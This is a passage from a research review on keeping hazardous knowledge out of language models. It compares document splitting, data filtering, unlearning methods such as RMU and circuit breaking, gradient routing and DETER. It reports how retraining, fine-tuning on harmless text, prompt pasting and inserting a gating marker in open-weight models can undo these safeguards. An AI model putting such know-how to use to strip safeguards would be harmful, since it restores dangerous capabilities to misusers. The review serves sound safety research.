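*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) keeps the hazardous knowledge in full. It trains a model to give hazardous answers only after a special marker and to refuse otherwise. The company running the model controls the marker, and the model refuses if a user types it into the prompt. This could suit a company that wants to give trusted users more access, but anyone running an open-weight model could insert the marker in the right place.

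Maini and colleagues instructed the rewriting model to make each sentence safe when read in isolation. Two facts that are dangerous only in combination already meet this standard, so a model told to preserve the information would probably leave both in the same document.

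## Splitting documents and the cost to useful knowledge

No published experiment seems to have split documents to keep hazardous facts apart, but researchers have often rearranged pretraining text for other reasons, usually to make models more accurate. Their results help show whether splitting a document would separate two facts in training, and how much useful knowledge the model would lose.

### How documents become training sequences

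Most web documents are shorter than a training sequence. *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual solution, which is to join all the documents end to end, with a marker after each, and cut the resulting stream into sequences of equal length. The cuts ignore where documents begin and end. In the paper's illustration, documents of 14, 7, 5, 2 and 3 tokens go into sequences of 8 tokens, and three of the five documents are split.

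Ordinary pretraining therefore already separates some facts by accident. If two facts are d tokens apart and a sequence holds L tokens, the chance that a cut falls between them is about d/L. For facts 200 tokens apart, that is about 10% with sequences of 2,048 tokens and 2.4% with sequences of 8,192. If the same pair appears in five documents, the chance that 2,048-token sequences separate it in all five is about 1 in 100,000.

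A deliberate split has the opposite problem, because both halves of the document can end up in one sequence. Whether the model then reads them together depends on the attention mask, the rule for which earlier tokens it can use. *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training* (Zhao, Qu and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard rule at the time, which let each token draw on everything before it in the sequence, including other documents, despite the marker between them. When 256 tokens of an unrelated document came before another document, the paper's models still placed 45–52% of their attention on the unrelated text at the 256th token of the second document.

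A stricter mask limits the model's attention to one document at a time, so the model can't process the two halves of a split document together, even when they are packed into the same sequence. This mask slowed training by 4% in Zhao and colleagues' implementation. *Regret Pre-training* (2026) uses such a mask to isolate the documents it packs together.

Without it, the outcome depends on how the developer arranges the documents. *In-context Pretraining* (Shi, Min and colleagues, 2023) used 235 million web documents averaging about 1,300 tokens, so a sequence of 8,192 tokens held about six. If a developer shuffles a corpus of that size at random, two particular documents have roughly a one in 40 million chance of sharing a sequence. But the paper's method places similar documents next to each other, and the two halves of a split article may well be each other's closest match. A developer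 who used this method after splitting could put the facts back together without noticing.

### Other copies of the same pair

Even a clean split affects only one document, and the same facts often appear together elsewhere. Yang and colleagues, who built SOCRATES, checked an older set of two-hop questions about celebrities, such as "What is the capital of this celebrity's country?" They searched Dolma, a public pretraining corpus, for documents that contained both the celebrity's name and the answer. They found at least one for 7,415 of the 8,693 questions (85.3%). The share was 100% for questions about the country's capital but only 21% for those about the country's name in Urdu. The true figures are probably higher, since they searched a single corpus and didn't include every alternative name.

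The search counted names rather than facts, and a page can mention a singer and Paris just because the singer performed there. Celebrities also appear in far more documents than most people or substances do, so the figure is weak evidence about obscure pairs.

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted documents for a wider range of subjects. For a question about where Dante was born, for example, they looked for documents that mention both Dante and Florence. Many questions in TriviaQA had between 100 and 100,000 such documents. Pairs that were common in one corpus also tended to be common in the other four they examined, so a developer is unlikely to avoid them by choosing different sources.

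This study also gives some idea of how hard the documents are to find. Identifying the people, places and things named in 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on one machine with 128 processor cores, which a large developer could easily afford. Accuracy was a bigger problem. The researchers read one matching document for each of 300 random questions. Only 33% contained enough to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. Splitting the remaining 40% would have disrupted harmless text without separating anything.

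Kandpal and colleagues also started with a list of pairs, which a developer would not have. The fourth premise, that developers can find and alter the relevant documents, is therefore most plausible for a short list of known pairs that appear in few documents.

### Changing what shares a sequence

Shi and colleagues tried the reverse of splitting by putting related documents in the same training sequence. They compared this with grouping documents at random, training models with up to 7 billion parameters on the same 306 billion tokens. Grouping related documents made the models better at using text in the prompt. Average reading comprehension scores rose from 37.6% to 43.2%, and scores on HotpotQA, whose questions require information from several passages, rose from 10.5% to 21.9%.

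The models did not get better at answering questions from memory. Their score on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, stayed at 17.0%, and their score on TriviaQA fell from 49.3% to 48.0%. The researchers suspect that the models trained on related documents memorised less.

Zhao and colleagues ran a similar comparison with 1.3-billion-parameter models and added the stricter mask. The table shows average recall on Natural Questions and TriviaQA without supporting text, and scores on HotpotQA with supporting text.

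| What the model could read together | Recall, 2,048-token sequences | Recall, 8,192-token sequences | HotpotQA, 2,048-token sequences | HotpotQA, 8,192-token sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random documents | 10.3% | 8.0% | 7.3% | 10.5% |
| Related documents | 11.3% | 8.2% | 10.3% | 14.5% |
| One document at a time | 11.6% | 11.0% | 8.3% | 12.6% |

Models trained on one document at a time had the best recall, while those trained on related documents together were best at combining passages in the prompt. This suggests that keeping documents apart removes little factual knowledge and may even add some. But neither study tested whether models could answer two-hop questions from memory, which is the ability that separation is meant to weaken.

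Newer work is consistent with these experiments from 2023 and 2024. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) cut 10 billion tokens of long books into sequences of 512 to 32,768 tokens and trained models with 20 million to 750 million parameters on each version. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions without supporting text rose with sequence length up to about 2,048 tokens, then fell. When the researchers filled long sequences with unrelated chunks instead, both the rise and the fall disappeared.

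Their explanation is that if a model can find a fact earlier in the same sequence, training puts less pressure on its parameters to store that fact. If so, splitting long documents could improve a model's memory for individual facts. This would help it retain useful knowledge, but a model that remembers two hazardous facts better can also combine them more reliably in writing.

### What a cut does to the text

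Ding and colleagues found that cutting documents unnecessarily also harms a model's performance. They packed whole documents into training sequences and cut only those too long for a single sequence. They trained 13-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of ordinary text packed this way, and others on the same text with the usual cuts. With sequences of 2,048 tokens, avoiding unnecessary cuts raised the average reading comprehension score from 46.7% to 48.9%. Scores for common sense and general knowledge barely changed, from 64.4% to 64.8%.

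The effect was clearest in code. A cut can put a variable's definition in one sequence and its use in the next, so the model learns to use names that it hasn't defined. Avoiding such cuts lowered the share of generated programs with this error from 5.1% to 2.4% on one test and from 9.5% to 4.0% on another. Cuts can cause a similar problem in ordinary prose. If a summary refers to "Monday morning" and the cut has removed the part of the article that gives the day, the model learns to state details that have no basis in the text.

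Ding and colleagues also use a mathematical model to show when the damage lasts. The first token in a sequence is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and each later token matches it with probability p. A model trained only on the later tokens always predicts worse than one trained on the full sequence, even with unlimited data. If p = 0.9, its loss on the token just after the first is about 8% higher. The gap shrinks quickly when p is high, because the later tokens usually match the missing one.

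The same is true of a split document. If the second half repeats the important information from the first, the cut does little harm but doesn't separate the facts either. If the second half doesn't repeat it, the cut may separate the facts, but that half makes less sense.

### Rare knowledge

Accidental cuts seem to harm rare knowledge more, because models can learn common facts from other documents. Avoiding unnecessary cuts raised accuracy from 43.9% to 46.7% on the harder questions in ARC, a set of school science questions, but made no significant difference on the easier ones. Ding and colleagues found that the harder set contained more questions whose main entities rarely appeared together in Wikipedia. With longer sequences, the gain on the harder questions was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

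Deliberate splitting would have a similar bias. It can separate a pair of facts only if few documents contain both, and the useful connections in those documents are probably also rare. If the pair is common, splitting a few documents removes almost no useful knowledge but also does little to separate the facts.

Kandpal and colleagues show that models tend to answer a factual question more accurately when more pretraining documents mention both the question's main entity and the answer. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when there were 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000. To test whether the documents caused the difference, the researchers trained one 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a corpus of English web text, and another on C4 without the matching documents for several hundred questions. The second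 model was substantially less accurate on questions that had lost many documents. Both models did poorly on questions that had few matching documents in the full corpus.

The removed documents made up about 30% of C4. Most of this loss presumably came from very common pairs, so separating only rare pairs would affect much less text. But the amount of affected text can grow quickly if a developer tries to alter every document that mentions two well-known things.

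However, the fall in accuracy doesn't measure how much useful knowledge splitting would remove. "Dante was born in Florence" is a single fact that connects two entities, so removing the documents that mention both removes the fact. A clean split would keep this sentence whole and separate it only from other facts, such as which river runs through Florence.

BLOOM is now an old model, but language models still lose or distort rare knowledge during training and use. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews how this happens.

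### New text that connects facts

In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) studied the value of connections by adding more of them to the training data. They started with 265 articles and short books containing 1.3 million tokens. GPT-4 Turbo listed the important people, places and concepts in each text, then wrote new passages about how pairs and triplets of them were related. The researchers then trained Llama 3 8B further on the resulting 455 million tokens.

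The model then answered multiple-choice questions about the original texts without seeing them. Its accuracy rose from 39.5% to 56.2%. This gain was about 80% of the improvement from a search system that put relevant passages in the model's prompt. Training on the original texts alone made the model slightly worse, and paraphrases of them helped much less than the new passages.

The researchers explain the gain with a mathematical model in which training teaches only the relations that a text states. If the documents relate A to B and B to C, the language model learns nothing about how A relates to C until another text connects them. Suppose there are 1,000 entities, and the documents relate each one to two others on average, chosen at random. The documents state only 0.2% of the possible relations, but chains of stated relations connect about 63% of all pairs. Under this assumption, most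 of what a corpus implies is never stated, so removing the few stated relations could cause a large loss of knowledge. The assumption that training teaches only stated relations is too pessimistic for current models, which can infer some of the unstated ones.

In the experiment, however, each new passage connected entities that already appeared together in a single text. Training on that text alone was not enough. The texts averaged about 5,000 tokens, and adding passages that explained how two things in them were related helped. This agrees with Karmim and colleagues' finding that it matters how a text combines two facts, not just whether it contains both. Splitting a long article between unconnected parts would therefore probably lose little useful knowledge, but it would also do little to reduce the danger.

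The new passages helped even though the model could reason in writing before it answered, so they must have improved its knowledge of the texts as well as its ability to combine facts without writing out its reasoning. Developers therefore can't assume that a chain of thought will make up for every connection they remove.

Interest in this kind of training text has since grown. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) presents the same method as a way for models to learn from small collections of documents. *WRAP++* (2026) uses the links between web pages to find pairs of related documents, then generates questions and answers that combine facts from both. The paper argues that models have more trouble recalling a fact that appears only in one narrow context.

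This is the opposite of separation, so a developer who split some documents and later used such a method on the same corpus might recreate the connections that splitting had removed, unless the method also excluded them.

### Science and medicine

Much useful expertise consists of connected facts. For example, tea reduces the body's absorption of iron, and some patients take iron tablets for anaemia. Together, these facts suggest that those patients should not take their tablets with tea. If a developer split a leaflet containing both facts into separate training documents, a model trained on them might not give this advice unless it reasoned in writing or had learned the connection elsewhere.

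Written reasoning would help a model just as much in the hazardous field as in useful ones, so splitting documents tends to harm useful answers more where it gives more protection. Both effects are greatest when the model must respond immediately.

The most recent experiment on arranging medical data doesn't show how large the cost would be. In *Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining*, Placidi, Stibbe and colleagues (2026) trained models with about 50 million parameters on hospital records, with each patient's diagnoses, treatments and test results forming one long sequence. In the standard arrangement, the model could use the end of one patient's record when predicting the start of another's. Preventing this slightly improved predictions of outcomes such as death in hospital. Ordering patients by the length of their records and changing how often each appeared in training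 improved them further. F1, a combined measure of accuracy, was 9.3% higher than in the standard arrangement.

These changes separated unrelated patients but did not deliberately break up any patient's own history. They suggest that separating unrelated material can help, but don't show what happens when a developer separates related facts. Placidi and colleagues also found that the version with the lowest loss didn't make the best clinical predictions. A developer who checked only the loss after splitting documents could therefore miss damage to medical knowledge.

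Most of the experiments on text also rearranged a whole corpus, whereas splitting for safety would change only a small part of it. Average scores would change little, and any damage would fall mostly in the fields closest to the hazard. To find it, a developer would need to test the model on questions that require connecting facts from those fields, both with and without written reasoning.

Splitting documents should remove less useful knowledge than filtering them. Every document that contains both facts also contains each one, so separating a pair affects no more documents than removing one of the facts from the corpus, and it keeps more of the text in each. But in tests, document filtering has had little effect on general abilities, so splitting has little room to improve on it except in neighbouring fields that those tests cover poorly. The fifth premise is most plausible for rare combinations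 of facts that are separately valuable to science or medicine, provided that the developer can find nearly every document that connects them.

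## Unlearning and suppression during training

Unlike filtering, unlearning starts with a model that has already learned the hazardous material. The surest way to remove that knowledge is to delete the material from the corpus and train again from scratch. Choi, Park and colleagues (2024) call this exact unlearning in *Breaking Chains*. It is effectively late filtering and requires another full pretraining run, so most research concerns approximate methods, which fine-tune the finished model.

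The simplest of these is gradient ascent. Ordinary training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on a text, and gradient ascent adjusts them to raise it:

θ(new) = θ + η∇ℓ(θ)

Gradient ascent updates the parameters by θ ← θ + η∇ℓ(θ), where θ stands for the parameters, ℓ for the loss on the text to forget and η for the step size. Ordinary training has a minus sign instead of the plus. This update does not protect other knowledge. When Choi and colleagues used gradient ascent on Llama 3.1 8B, the model's accuracy on facts it should have kept fell from 99% to 12%. Most methods therefore also train on text from the retain domain.

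Approximate unlearning methods often leave the knowledge in the parameters. *Deep Ignorance* quotes earlier researchers who found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities and seldom changes them. Asking questions alone can't distinguish a model with suppressed knowledge from one that never learned it, so measuring how much retraining brings the knowledge back is a more informative test.

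### RMU and circuit breaking

Nathaniel Li and colleagues published RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) together with the WMDP test in 2024. It changes a model's representations, the lists of numbers that the network computes for each token as text passes through its layers. Fine-tuning aims to move these representations towards a random vector when the model reads text from the forget domain, and to keep them close to those of the original model when it reads text from the retain domain. If this works, the later layers receive noise when the text is about a forbidden subject and their usual input otherwise.

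Circuit breaking protects the retain domain in the same way, but on the forget domain it trains the model to produce representations (h) at right angles to the original model's (h₀), aiming for h · h₀ = 0. This is meant to erase whatever later layers could have read directly from the original representation. *Deep Ignorance* trained small sets of added parameters at six layers to do this.

Before any retraining, circuit breaking and document filtering worked about equally well in that study. Circuit breaking lowered scores slightly more on multiple-choice questions, while filtering did slightly better on questions shown without answer options. Both had minor effects on general abilities.

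### How much retraining undoes each method

Researchers usually compare the durability of safeguards by counting how many tokens of forget-domain text a model must train on before it predicts such text as well as a model with no safeguard. Rathi and Radford did this for medicine in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing token removal took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, undoing loss masking took 3 times as many, and undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many. The RMU model started with a much higher medical loss than any of the filtered models, but its loss dropped steeply almost as soon as retraining began. For every method, larger models needed less retraining as a share of pretraining, and this share fell fastest for RMU.

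*Beyond Data Filtering* reports a much larger gap between RMU and document filtering. Shilov and colleagues trained 254-million-parameter models on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. Undoing RMU took 13 million tokens. Undoing a weak filter, which dropped only biology articles, took 85 million, and undoing a strict filter, which also dropped medicine, chemistry and the environment, took 92 million. Filtering therefore took about seven times as many tokens to undo as RMU, compared with 1.5 times in Rathi and Radford's study. The studies differ in subject, corpus and model size, and neither explains why their results differ. Both found that filtering lasts longer, but how much longer seems to depend heavily on the set-up.

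In *Deep Ignorance*, training on harmless Wikipedia text was enough to undo circuit breaking, so a company that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own documents could remove the safeguard by accident.

Unlike filtering, circuit breaking often stopped models from using hazardous text in the prompt. That could matter for separation, which a user can undo by pasting both facts into the prompt. But circuit breaking trains a model to react to text from a forbidden subject. Ana's birthday and a table for twelve do not belong to such a subject, so a model trained this way could probably still combine them.

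*Deep Ignorance* recommends combining data filtering with circuit breaking, because a model with both resisted a wider range of attacks than a model with either one alone.

### Deducing a deleted fact

A deleted fact can also return without retraining, if the model can infer it from the facts it retains. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) formally defined this problem in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*. For example, suppose a model stores three facts: Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross, her husband is Xavier Ross, and Wyatt's father is Xavier. Deleting only the first fact achieves little, because the other two imply it under the study's rules about families.

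Let K be the set of facts the model knows, U the facts that unlearning removes, and R a set of rules for deducing facts from one another. The deductive closure Ω(K \ U, R) contains the remaining facts and everything that follows from them. The model has deeply unlearned a fact k if

k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

Separation fails this test because it deliberately keeps every component fact in the corpus, so whatever follows from those facts stays in the closure. Separation relies entirely on the deduction being hard for the model, a factor the definition does not include.

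For most facts there are several smallest sets of deletions that would block every deduction. Wu and colleagues compare what a method removed with the set U* that it came closest to removing completely:

recall = |U ∩ U*| / |U*|

Accuracy is the share of all the facts outside U* that the model keeps. A perfect method scores 1 on both.

The researchers taught four models 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people, with 48 rules connecting the relationships. They then tried to remove 55 facts, one at a time, with four unlearning methods. Gradient ascent could delete a target fact on its own without much damage. Deep unlearning also requires that the model can't deduce the target from other facts, which could require deleting more than ten of them. No method reached 0.8 with any model on both recall, which measures how completely those facts were deleted, and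 the share of other facts kept. The best result was gradient ascent on Llama 2 7B, which kept 77% of the other facts on average once recall had reached 0.8. Unlearning damaged knowledge of family relationships more than knowledge of birthplaces or jobs. The damage therefore fell mostly on facts closely related to the target, which would include the useful facts near a hazard.

Newer models have the same difficulty. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B on facts from the Harry Potter novels. A model that no longer recalls that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings may still be able to infer it from knowing that Arthur is the father of both. The paper calls such a chain of facts a supporting path. The researchers chose the 100 facts known to each model that had the most supporting paths, and found 2,794 paths for Gemma and 3,197 for Qwen,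 or about 30 per fact. A typical fact will have fewer, but the number suggests how many pairings a developer might have to split to keep a model from inferring one well-connected fact.

Their method looks for a minimum cut, the set of facts with the lowest total weight whose removal breaks every path it has found. Facts that the model holds with more confidence have a higher weight. Removing Arthur's relation to Ron breaks the path above, so his relation to Ginny can stay. The table shows results with gradient ascent. A path counts as fully broken if the model gets any fact on it wrong, and as partly broken if the model's confidence has fallen. The third column gives the share of nearby facts on which the model's answer did not change.

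| Model and facts removed | Supporting paths broken | Nearby answers unchanged | Reasoning test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, targets only | 0.80 | 88.5% | 89.4% |
| Qwen, targets and all supporting facts | 0.96 | 70.7% | 87.4% |
| Qwen, targets and minimum cut | 0.93 | 74.5% | 88.6% |
| Gemma, targets only | 0.55 | 88.8% | 74.0% |
| Gemma, targets and all supporting facts | 1.00 | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma, targets and minimum cut | 0.69 | 90.5% | 69.8% |

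Gemma got a perfect score, but it also changed its answers about all the nearby facts and failed the whole reasoning test. Its score on a test of general knowledge fell only from 76.0% to 73.8%. The minimum cut avoided this damage but left nearly a third of the supporting knowledge in place by this measure. On Qwen, the minimum cut broke most of the paths and changed about a quarter of the nearby answers. Results also worsened as the number of targets grew. Qwen's score, averaged over five unlearning methods, fell from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.73 for 200.

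Wang and colleagues measure whether the supporting facts survive, but they do not ask the model to deduce the target from them. Their scores therefore don't measure how often the model would succeed, with or without writing out its reasoning. The surviving facts may be useless to a model that can't combine them.

### Indirect questions

Choi and colleagues removed single facts from a model, such as who runs Tesla, and then asked it two- to four-hop questions that depend on those facts, such as where Tesla's chief executive was born. They removed the facts with negative preference optimisation, which treats the unwanted answers as examples to avoid, and also trained the model on facts to keep.

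On Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on the deleted facts fell from 99.2% to 66.8%. Accuracy on multi-hop questions that required those facts fell less, from 98.1% to 90.0%, and accuracy on other multi-hop questions fell by about 3 points. On the smaller Phi-3.5 Mini, accuracy on the deleted facts fell from 89.1% to 36.6%, while accuracy on the questions that depended on them rose from 81.4% to 88.5%.

The measure is generous because it is based on how the model ranks the correct answer, not on whether the model can produce it. Llama scored much lower when it wrote its own answers, which had a 29.2% overlap with the correct ones before unlearning and 29.1% after. By either measure, unlearning a fact had little effect on questions that used it indirectly.

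If a model can't name the head of Tesla after unlearning but can still give that person's birthplace, it may have learned the birthplace by association, from text that mentions both Tesla and Pretoria. Another possibility is that the model has a second copy of the deleted fact. Johnston and colleagues found signs that models learn a fact separately for each position in a chain, so unlearning that targets direct questions could miss the other copy. Choi and colleagues did not test either explanation. Their remedy breaks a question into single steps and refuses to answer if the unlearned model is uncertain about any of them. It needs the original model to answer the steps, so it doesn't help a developer who publishes the parameters.

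The newest benchmark gives a less uniform picture. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, tested six unlearning methods on three models, with direct questions and six kinds of indirect one. The kinds include chains of facts, aliases, the elimination of alternatives and reasoning backwards from a consequence that did not occur. Their score is the relative fall in accuracy:

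forget quality = 1 − (accuracy after unlearning / accuracy before)

RMU was not especially weak on chained questions. Forget quality was 22% for direct questions and 33% for chained ones on Llama 3.1 8B, 18% and 22% on Qwen3 14B, and 51% and 49% on Qwen3 32B. Results varied much more on other kinds of question. RMU lowered accuracy on elimination questions by 81% on Llama and by 14% on Qwen3 14B. Another method, which changes how a model attends to important words, raised Llama's accuracy at applying a general rule to a particular case by more than half.

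Language models wrote and checked these questions, and some answers, such as the name of a continent, are easy to guess because there are few options. Even so, a developer who tested only direct questions and chains could miss much of what a model still knows. This is also a problem for separation, because nearly all the evidence for it comes from chains.

### Confining knowledge to part of the network

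Because knowledge is difficult to remove from a finished model, some researchers have intervened during pretraining. Cloud and colleagues proposed gradient routing in 2024. A gradient specifies how training should change each parameter, and their method controls which parameters a given text can change. Hazardous text mainly changes a small, designated part of the network, which the developer deletes after training.

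Selective Gradient Masking, a successor method by Shilov and colleagues, reserves the parameters of one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 other internal units in each block of the network. Only these parameters change when the model trains on text labelled as biology. For some of the text labelled as harmless, the method switches them off so that the rest of the network learns to work without them. The remaining text trains the whole network as usual. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

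The method is attractive because it tolerates labelling errors. Once the designated part of the model has specialised in biology, unlabelled biology text tends to change that part too. The researchers measured this with a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, where Spanish was the knowledge to remove. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the designated part, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled text. With filtering, the model would have learned from all 144 million tokens. The amount of Spanish that remained after deletion shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

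On Wikipedia, the method removed more biology knowledge than either filter at any given level of general knowledge. It slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 6%. Undoing the removal took 92 million tokens, the same as for the strict filter, so the method's advantage is that it tolerates bad labels, not that it is more durable. The models were too small for tests such as WMDP, so the researchers relied on loss. They expect the method, like filtering, to be weak against hazardous text in the prompt.

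Tolerance of labelling errors may not help with the fourth premise, that developers can find the relevant documents. The designated part of the model absorbs unlabelled biology because that text resembles labelled biology, but two harmless facts from different fields may not resemble any of the labelled text.

### Suppression on top of filtering

Glarou and Jaggi propose DETER, a method for suppressing the hazardous subject throughout pretraining. It first filters out documents containing 20% of the corpus's tokens. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, it takes one step of gradient ascent on the most medical quarter of the removed text. Gradient ascent severely damages a finished model, but here the ordinary training between ascent steps can repair the damage.

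At 1.03 billion parameters, undoing DETER took 2.09 million tokens, more than 20 times the 100,000 needed to undo document filtering alone in the same study. The advantage grew with model size, from a factor of 3 at 113 million parameters to almost 14 at 521 million.

The damage to useful knowledge was smaller than one might expect. In the largest model, the loss on correct answers to biology questions rose by 0.59 relative to an unfiltered model, compared with rises of 0.44 for document filtering and 1.01 for token removal. General loss barely changed.

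Glarou and Jaggi also applied RMU to a filtered model. Before retraining, its medical loss had increased by 4.69, compared with 4.09 for the DETER model, so it seemed to have less medical knowledge. But retraining undid the effect in only 150,000 tokens, 1.5 times as many as for filtering alone. This ratio doesn't contradict Rathi and Radford's, since they applied RMU to an unfiltered model. The result shows that a model's apparent lack of knowledge is a poor predictor of how much retraining is needed to reverse it.

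In absolute terms, DETER's protection is still weak. Two million tokens of retraining is less text than 20 novels and about 0.01% of the model's original training data. After longer retraining, the DETER model was no worse at medical questions than one trained with token removal. The experiments also used medical knowledge as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge, and nobody has tried the method on models close to the size of current ones.

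### Unlearning compared with separation

The main practical advantage of unlearning is that a developer can use it to address a hazard discovered after training, with some fine-tuning. Separation, like filtering, gradient routing and DETER, requires the developer to recognise the hazard before pretraining. This is a serious limitation when the hazard comes from combining harmless facts, because the danger may not be apparent until someone has put them together.

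Unlearning usually targets facts, while separation targets the link between them. But deleting only a conclusion from a trained model has nearly the same result that separation is meant to achieve, because the model keeps the component facts and no longer recalls the connection outright. Researchers who study deep unlearning count this as a failure, since anyone who obtains the component facts can deduce the conclusion. Whether it is good enough depends on how much protection comes from having to make that deduction, which takes little effort when the reasoning is written out.

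Deep unlearning is the only approach here that explicitly addresses combinations of facts. It starts from a known conclusion, searches backwards for the facts that support it, and removes at least one fact from every path to that conclusion. Developers can therefore use it only if they can name the dangerous conclusions in advance, and it removes facts that separation is supposed to preserve.

Splitting text might still be useful preparation for unlearning. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, fine-tuned three models on 862 facts about 100 invented people and then tried to remove 100 of the facts. They scored each method's selectivity on a scale where 0.5 means that the model loses the target facts and the facts it should keep at the same rate, and higher scores are better. When the training text wove a person's facts together in one passage,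 most scores were close to 0.5. When each fact had its own sentence within the passage, scores rose by 0.09 to 0.14. Unlearning was also more selective when the facts to be removed filled whole passages.

The researchers suggest identifying likely removal targets in advance and rewriting the training text to keep them apart from other content. Removing known targets before training seems simpler, but the researchers answer that removal requests often arrive only after a model is in use. Their purpose differs from that of keeping two hazardous facts apart, and they tested the method only in fine-tuning. But their argument does not depend on the first premise, because co-location could make a fact harder to remove selectively even in a model that easily combines scattered facts.
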